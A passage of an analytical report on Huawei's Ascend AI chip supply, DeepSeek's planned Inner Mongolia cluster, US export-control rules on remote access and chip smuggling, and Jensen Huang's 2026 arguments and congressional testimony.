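Huawei then raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted at its annual conference in September that it could not keep up with demand. Huawei also moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

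These orders show strong demand for Ascends, but they do not show that customers prefer them to Nvidia's chips, because Beijing has limited the choice. It banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, and Tencent said soon afterwards that it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to Chinese hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a later Financial Times report that Beijing had told technology companies to use Nvidia's chips mainly in their operations abroad. Epoch AI writes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

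In making a commercial case for Ascends, Xu conceded that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but said that customers can count on getting them. Huawei has too few chips to meet demand, but Xu meant that no foreign government can cut off the supply, as Washington had with the H20.

ServerNews also traces Beijing's campaign for domestic chips to the H20 ban. This supports Huang's claim that American controls pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei, though the campaign continued after Washington approved the H200.

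### DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia

In early September 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* places the site in Ulanqab, puts its capacity at about one gigawatt, and says part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028. The 160,000 chips would use only some of the site's capacity.

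The order would fill about 20 of Huawei's largest supernodes. It equals half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026, and Huawei also has other customers to supply. Bloomberg's sources put the year's output in the low hundreds of thousands and said that delivery might take more than a year, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*.

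The order for 160,000 950DTs is small by Nvidia's standards. On paper, the chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an amount Nvidia adds in little more than a day. DeepSeek's tests of V4.1 Flash suggest that roughly 50,000 B200s could do the same work.

DeepSeek expected to cut the price of V4 Pro sharply once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 supernodes in quantity. It had not done so by 7 September, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* ("DeepSeek data centre reportedly to buy 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips", 2026), and it is unclear whether it has since. More supply would help DeepSeek serve Pro to more people, but Huawei's 60% price rise leaves it less room to lower the price.

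### The chips behind other Chinese models

DeepSeek's plan follows a common pattern in China. The Straits Times reports that the country's leading labs still train mostly on Nvidia's chips but use more Chinese hardware to run the finished models. A September Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), also quotes analysts who say that training in China often relies on American chips.

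Li reported in November that DeepSeek will train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027. If that is right, DeepSeek may soon break the pattern, but Bloomberg's sources had described no such plan two months earlier. DeepSeek may have changed its mind, or the two sets of sources may have been talking about different periods.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, about 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Outlook Business, which reports this, doesn't say who made them. If Huawei did, this is much stronger evidence that its training software works than the post-training of V4 on about 1,000 Ascends. If another company did, it suggests that Chinese developers might leave Nvidia without all moving to Huawei. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has finished a data centre designed for domestic processors. It is unclear which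 chips were used to train or serve Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese open-weight models of late 2026.

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, says that software used to be the main obstacle for Ascend, but that this has changed in the past 18 months. ServerNews reports that HiSilicon told reporters leading labs now consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago. HiSilicon is not neutral, but DeepSeek's work on TileLang and DeepInfer is consistent with its claims.

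Epoch AI takes seriously the possibility that Huawei will develop the kind of flywheel Huang fears. Labs that are short of computing power have a strong incentive to get more performance out of Ascend chips, and in doing so they find faults that Huawei can fix. They can also tell Huawei early what their next models will need. Because many of them publish their work, Huawei may learn more from them than Nvidia learns from secretive American labs. Epoch AI calls this process "nascent".

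### Ascend chips outside China

Huang's prediction is about what happens when Chinese AI spreads to the rest of the world, but Huawei has barely started outside China. The Straits Times describes a Beijing-backed campaign, led by Huawei, to export Chinese AI technology, and says Huawei is exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets. Outlook Business mentions small quantities for overseas customers. Neither gives the size of any installation.

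In September, Xu acknowledged that Huawei supplies a limited number of foreign customers but said it had no plans to expand abroad for now, because customers in China come first. He expected it to be some time before anyone outside China saw Huawei as a threat to Nvidia. Xu has a reason to play down exports, since alarm in Washington could bring tighter controls, but the shortage in China makes his account believable.

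If Huawei had exported a tenth of its 2026 output, those 150,000 chips would have been equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, or 0.4% of what Nvidia made that year. Some foreign buyers would not want them, because under US guidance from May 2025, using an Ascend chip anywhere may break US export controls. That is a serious risk for a company that also needs American technology.

It is hard to say whether Huawei could compete on price. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. Tech Buzz China estimates that a B300 does the work of three to five Ascends, so at those prices replacing one with 950DTs would cost at least $60,000. But $20,000 may be too high. Huawei's forecast revenue of $12 billion, spread over 1.5 million chips, comes to $8,000 each. At that price, three Ascends would cost much less than a B300 and five would cost the same. However, the 950DT surely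 costs more than Huawei's average chip because it uses the scarcest memory, and the 60% increase has raised its price further.

Despite the shortage, Huawei could supply small projects abroad that might matter politically. In DeepSeek's tests of V4.1 Flash, each 950DT served 64 users at 131 tokens per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips, less than 1% of Huawei's output for the year, could generate answers for 640,000 people at once, not counting the chips needed to process their prompts. If Beijing wanted a friendly government to run its public services on Ascends, Huawei could supply the chips without much effect on customers at home. A few such projects would give Huawei reference customers abroad, though not the large base of machines that draws developers to CUDA.

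Larger exports depend mainly on memory supply. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei's 2030 chip output has the computing power of 12 to 18 million H100s, at least 13 times the 2026 level. Huawei might then have plenty of chips to sell abroad, but their total computing power would still be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Huang told Patel that Americans would notice the spread of China's stack in a few years. On these estimates, Huawei is unlikely to have enough chips for that to happen much before 2030.

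## Huang's argument in Washington, from April to December 2026

Huang gave his warning to argue that Washington should let Nvidia compete in China. Over the next eight months, American policy mostly moved the other way. By December, members of Congress were questioning him about Nvidia chips that had reached China illegally.

### The Entity List and chip sales

When Huang spoke, some people in Washington wanted the Commerce Department to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, as The Next Web noted on 18 April. Because DeepSeek has its headquarters in China, anyone who sends it advanced American chips already needs a licence, wherever the chips go. A listing would extend the requirement to more ordinary American goods and technology, but people could still download DeepSeek's models.

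By Huang's reasoning, a listing would backfire. Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get the most out of the H800 for R1, and losing that help would give DeepSeek another reason to work with Huawei. But if Reuters was right that DeepSeek had withheld V4 from Nvidia, the two companies may already have had little contact.

The Entity List also had a gap, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to list a company's subsidiaries by name to restrict them. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the rule about six weeks later. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, until *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027.

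Throughout this period Nvidia could seek licences to sell the H200 in China, but by September it had sold only small batches there. In May Huang said demand was lacking because China had all the chips it needed. He said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and was now exporting its technology and competing with American companies around the world, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026).

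This was a stronger claim than Huang had made in April, when he described Huawei's spread abroad as something Americans would notice in a few years. The evidence for it was thin. Four months later Xu said Huawei had only a limited number of foreign customers and no plans for more. The remark about chips is also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's complaint in April that a shortage was limiting V4 Pro. Part of Huang's answer concerned China's national-security needs, and if he meant only those, he may have been right.

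Huang's claim that China has enough chips doesn't help his case for sales much either. If it's true, controls on Nvidia do little to slow China's AI, as he says, but Chinese developers also have little reason to return to CUDA when Washington lifts the controls.

### The dispute over banning Chinese open models

In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, and officials in Washington began to consider restrictions on Chinese AI. Huang opposed a ban. On 22 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* that Huang called models like Kimi "excellent" and thought Americans should embrace them. Two days later, Liang (2026) wrote in *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban* that Huang was increasingly forceful in arguing that American companies should stay free to use Chinese open models.

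On 28 July Huang discussed open models in Washington with Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models* (Hess, 2026) placed Huang's comments in a wider argument over open and closed models.

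Huang had warned Patel in April that China's stack would overtake America's because Chinese models are open, yet in July he was encouraging Americans to use them. The two positions are consistent if his concern is the hardware the models run on. He had said in March that the American stack should be ready to receive Chinese models, and in April that it would be foolish to let the world divide into two ecosystems.

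If Huang's premises are right, a ban would make that division more likely. American companies that run Kimi or DeepSeek models mostly use Nvidia's chips, which gives Chinese developers a reason to keep supporting CUDA. A ban would remove those users, while people in India or the Middle East could still download the same weights. Chinese developers would then have fewer users on Nvidia's hardware and a larger share on Huawei's.

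Huang's April argument helps identify a risk in his July position. Every American company that builds a product on Kimi gives Chinese developers more influence. This doesn't hurt Nvidia as long as new Chinese models run well on its chips from the day they are released, as V4 did. But if Chinese developers later began to tune their models for Huawei's chips first, those American companies would be among the customers affected. A ban could limit that dependence, and so could American developers releasing open models good enough to compete.

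Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose a ban. Companies need hardware to run an open model, and a free model leaves them more money to spend on hardware.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The existing controls required a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company, but Chinese developers could rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. Renting gave them a third choice besides buying Nvidia's chips and building on Huawei's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals.

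The rule took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final" rule, which means it applies immediately although the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. It covers the same kind of chips as earlier rules but uses the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

| What needs a licence | From when | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
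| Sending advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, that supplies a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | 19 November 2026 | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| Continuing to supply such companies from a data centre that already did so | 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect | The same |
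| Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | 19 November 2026 | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting |

A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a lab can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips, the owner or operator has to apply for the licence. BIS will decide these applications case by case.

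The licence requirement starts at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, and a B200 does 4,500 TFLOPS in eight-bit arithmetic, so the limit in B200s is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{4{,}500 \times 8} \approx 333$$

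The limit works out to 333 B200s, which is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 would be 2.7 times the limit. But 333 B200s are still a useful amount of computing power. At a quarter of their peak speed, they could pre-train V4 Flash in about 11 weeks and V4 Pro in about ten months. Judging by DeepSeek's own charts, they could also generate V4.1 Flash's answers for roughly 43,000 people at once.

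BIS adds up the chips in data centres that work together, to stop operators from presenting one large cluster as several smaller ones. A Chinese company might still rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected data centres. This would suit inference, since each site can answer its own users, but not training one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly. The exception for recommender systems may be harder to police, because a customer can use the same GPUs to train a language model.

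The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has left designers from countries such as China fewer ways to rebut that presumption. This probably changes little for Huawei, since it lost access to foreign factories in 2020. It matters more to other Chinese designers that hoped to compete with Nvidia.

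Finally, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences that it had never enforced. None of the changes reversed the January policy on selling the H200 to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced the rule on 15 November. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which was unusual because the bureau normally writes its own export rules. Huang was not running Nvidia at the time. He had resigned earlier that month, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to CBS News's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026).

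Companies reacted quickly. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related data centres. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

The licence requirement for South-East Asia may matter as much to Huang's argument as the limit on renting. In April he had named the region as a place where Americans would one day find China's stack already established, and Huawei is exploring Malaysia as a market. A Malaysian cloud company now needs Washington's permission to buy Nvidia's best chips, which gives it a reason to consider Huawei's. But Huawei has few chips to offer it for now, and American guidance still treats using Ascends as a likely breach of export controls.

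### The bills on remote access and chipmaking tools

Two bills, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) and the MATCH Act, would go further than the November rule. The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking tools and aims to align allied countries' limits with American ones. Nanos and colleagues listed both bills as pending on 4 December.

RASA matters because the statute behind BIS's rules lets it regulate the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. The November rule therefore applies to chips on their way to a data centre, or to a change in how their owner uses them. A law on remote access could regulate the rental itself. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, and that chips that stay in the country need no export licence. A remote access law might help with that gap.

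The two bills would affect Huang's scenario in opposite ways. RASA would make Nvidia's chips harder to rent, which would increase Chinese demand for Huawei's. MATCH would make it harder for SMIC and China's memory makers to expand, so Huawei could meet less of that demand. If Congress passed both, Chinese labs would most likely have less total computing power in the short run.

### How many restricted Nvidia chips have reached China

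SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. In its V4 tests, it used a figure of 2.17 kilowatts for each B200, including the chip's share of the data centre's power. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 690,000 B200s, which have the computing power of 1.6 million H100s. If the chips were all H200s, which need perhaps 1.4 kilowatts each, there would be about 1.1 million. Either way, they would have more computing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, which would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, though the Nvidia chips may have arrived over several years.

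Nanos and colleagues explain part of the evidence, which comes from trade statistics:

1. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures.
2. They divide the value of the servers that come through Malaysia and Indonesia by their number. The average is $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.
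3. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is higher than for servers sent to the United States. They conclude that many of the machines contain AI chips.

On this basis they count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

The first step proves little, because it counts all servers that take an indirect route, whether or not they are legal. Ordinary servers, which China may buy freely, fall under the same customs code. The prices are better evidence, since few machines without AI chips cost $400,000. Licensed H200s could account for some of the trade, but Nvidia sold less than about $800 million of them a quarter.

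The public figures still don't reach 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 for a server with eight GPUs, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 GPUs, which would need about 0.5 gigawatts. The other two thirds of the estimate must come from earlier years, routes these figures miss, or private sources that SemiAnalysis doesn't publish. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. They also call the trade statistics "infallible", which is too strong for an inference from average prices. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to the full data. There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but 1.5 gigawatts is a rough figure.

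In December 2025 Huang scoffed at the idea of smuggling whole data centres. On 24 June 2026 he instead told shareholders that building with smuggled chips was a dead end, because smugglers can't get support or repairs from Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). The lack of support would discourage a small company, but a lab like DeepSeek writes its own kernels and can replace a broken GPU with another smuggled one.

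On 3 December Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He also described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology that helps locate its chips.

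Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that Nvidia had stopped supplying in June 2025. Huang said that inspections had made Nvidia suspect that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Still, he had not believed that it was sending chips to China, and he promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

Many Chinese developers could get Nvidia's chips by renting them or buying smuggled ones, which complicates the first premise of Huang's April argument, that Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips build on Huawei's. This access helps explain why the leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia hardware four years after the first controls on advanced chips. The illegal trade has kept some Chinese developers on CUDA, as Huang hoped legal sales would.

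The leaks also make it hard to reach a simple verdict on the controls. Huang blamed the controls for pushing China towards Huawei, and his critics credit them with America's lead in computing power, but neither view describes controls that were fully enforced. If the November rule and stricter enforcement close most of the leaks, Chinese labs will depend on Huawei more than they ever have, which will be a fairer test of the premise.

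### Huang before Congress in December

Huang declined to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, replied that Americans deserved answers in public, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

On 1 December, Huang answered questions from two House committees under oath and behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. In a five-page statement, he argued mainly that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Alois, 2026, *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today*). He had made the same argument in April, but this time he left out the warning. He also accepted that "national security must set the boundaries" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set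 the boundaries’*).

Huang defended open models at the same session. He told the committees that researchers can use them to examine AI systems and their safety, startups can build businesses on them, and established companies can use them to reinvent themselves. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026) reports that he now attached conditions. He said Americans should be free to use open and closed models once those models have passed rigorous evaluation, and that the models should have suitable safety protections and comply with American law and national-security requirements.

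Those conditions are a real concession, because a government that wanted to keep out Kimi or DeepSeek could set an evaluation they would fail, or decide that no Chinese model meets its security requirements. Huang may have expected most Chinese models to pass fair tests.

*Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in Tom's Hardware, described Nvidia's aims as "securing a future for open-weight AI and keeping CUDA relevant". The two aims are connected because companies that run open models themselves want hardware on which everything already works, which for now is usually Nvidia's.

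The Republican chairmen of three House committees were not persuaded. On 23 November, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026), they had said they wanted answers about the "mass smuggling" of Nvidia's products, the products' diversion to the Chinese military, and their "key role" in advancing China's AI. The last complaint is central to their disagreement with Huang, who had told Patel that it was good news when an AI model ran best on American technology, whoever made the model. The chairmen see a Chinese model that runs on Nvidia's chips as evidence of harm.

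After the interview, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to the security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). His committee complained in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or why it had stopped selling to the company. Two days later Huang did give the Senate a reason, the one about the boxes. Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, published the full interview on 4 December, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

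Huang submitted a shorter written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), for the Senate hearing on 3 December. He set out three principles: the world should build its AI on American technology, America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and open models are important to American innovation. He had made the first two points to Patel. He did not mention Huawei, DeepSeek or CUDA, or ask for permission to sell more chips to China. He wrote that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply with the policy, whatever it was.

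The omission is understandable, because the hearing was about how Nvidia's chips had reached China, and a warning that China might stop using them would have sounded like an excuse. Huang also wrote that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA’s place in geopolitics", although he had spoken about geopolitics with great confidence in April.

Warren revived one part of the April debate by asking whether Nvidia had understated the risk of Chinese military use in its applications for export licences. Huang defended the company's view that China's military was unlikely to rely on American technology. That may be true of weapons, since an army has good reason to avoid a rival's chips. It is less reassuring about AI models, because a civilian lab can train a model on Nvidia's chips and the army can then run it on Huawei's.

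Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, rejected Huang's framing of the contest. He said in his opening remarks that the race with China was "not simply about market share" and that the door to advanced chips "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren agreed with Scott about the danger and also blamed the Trump administration for allowing the sales.

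The White House was friendlier to Huang. He told the senators that while he was away from Nvidia, Trump had called him twice (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the export licences, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
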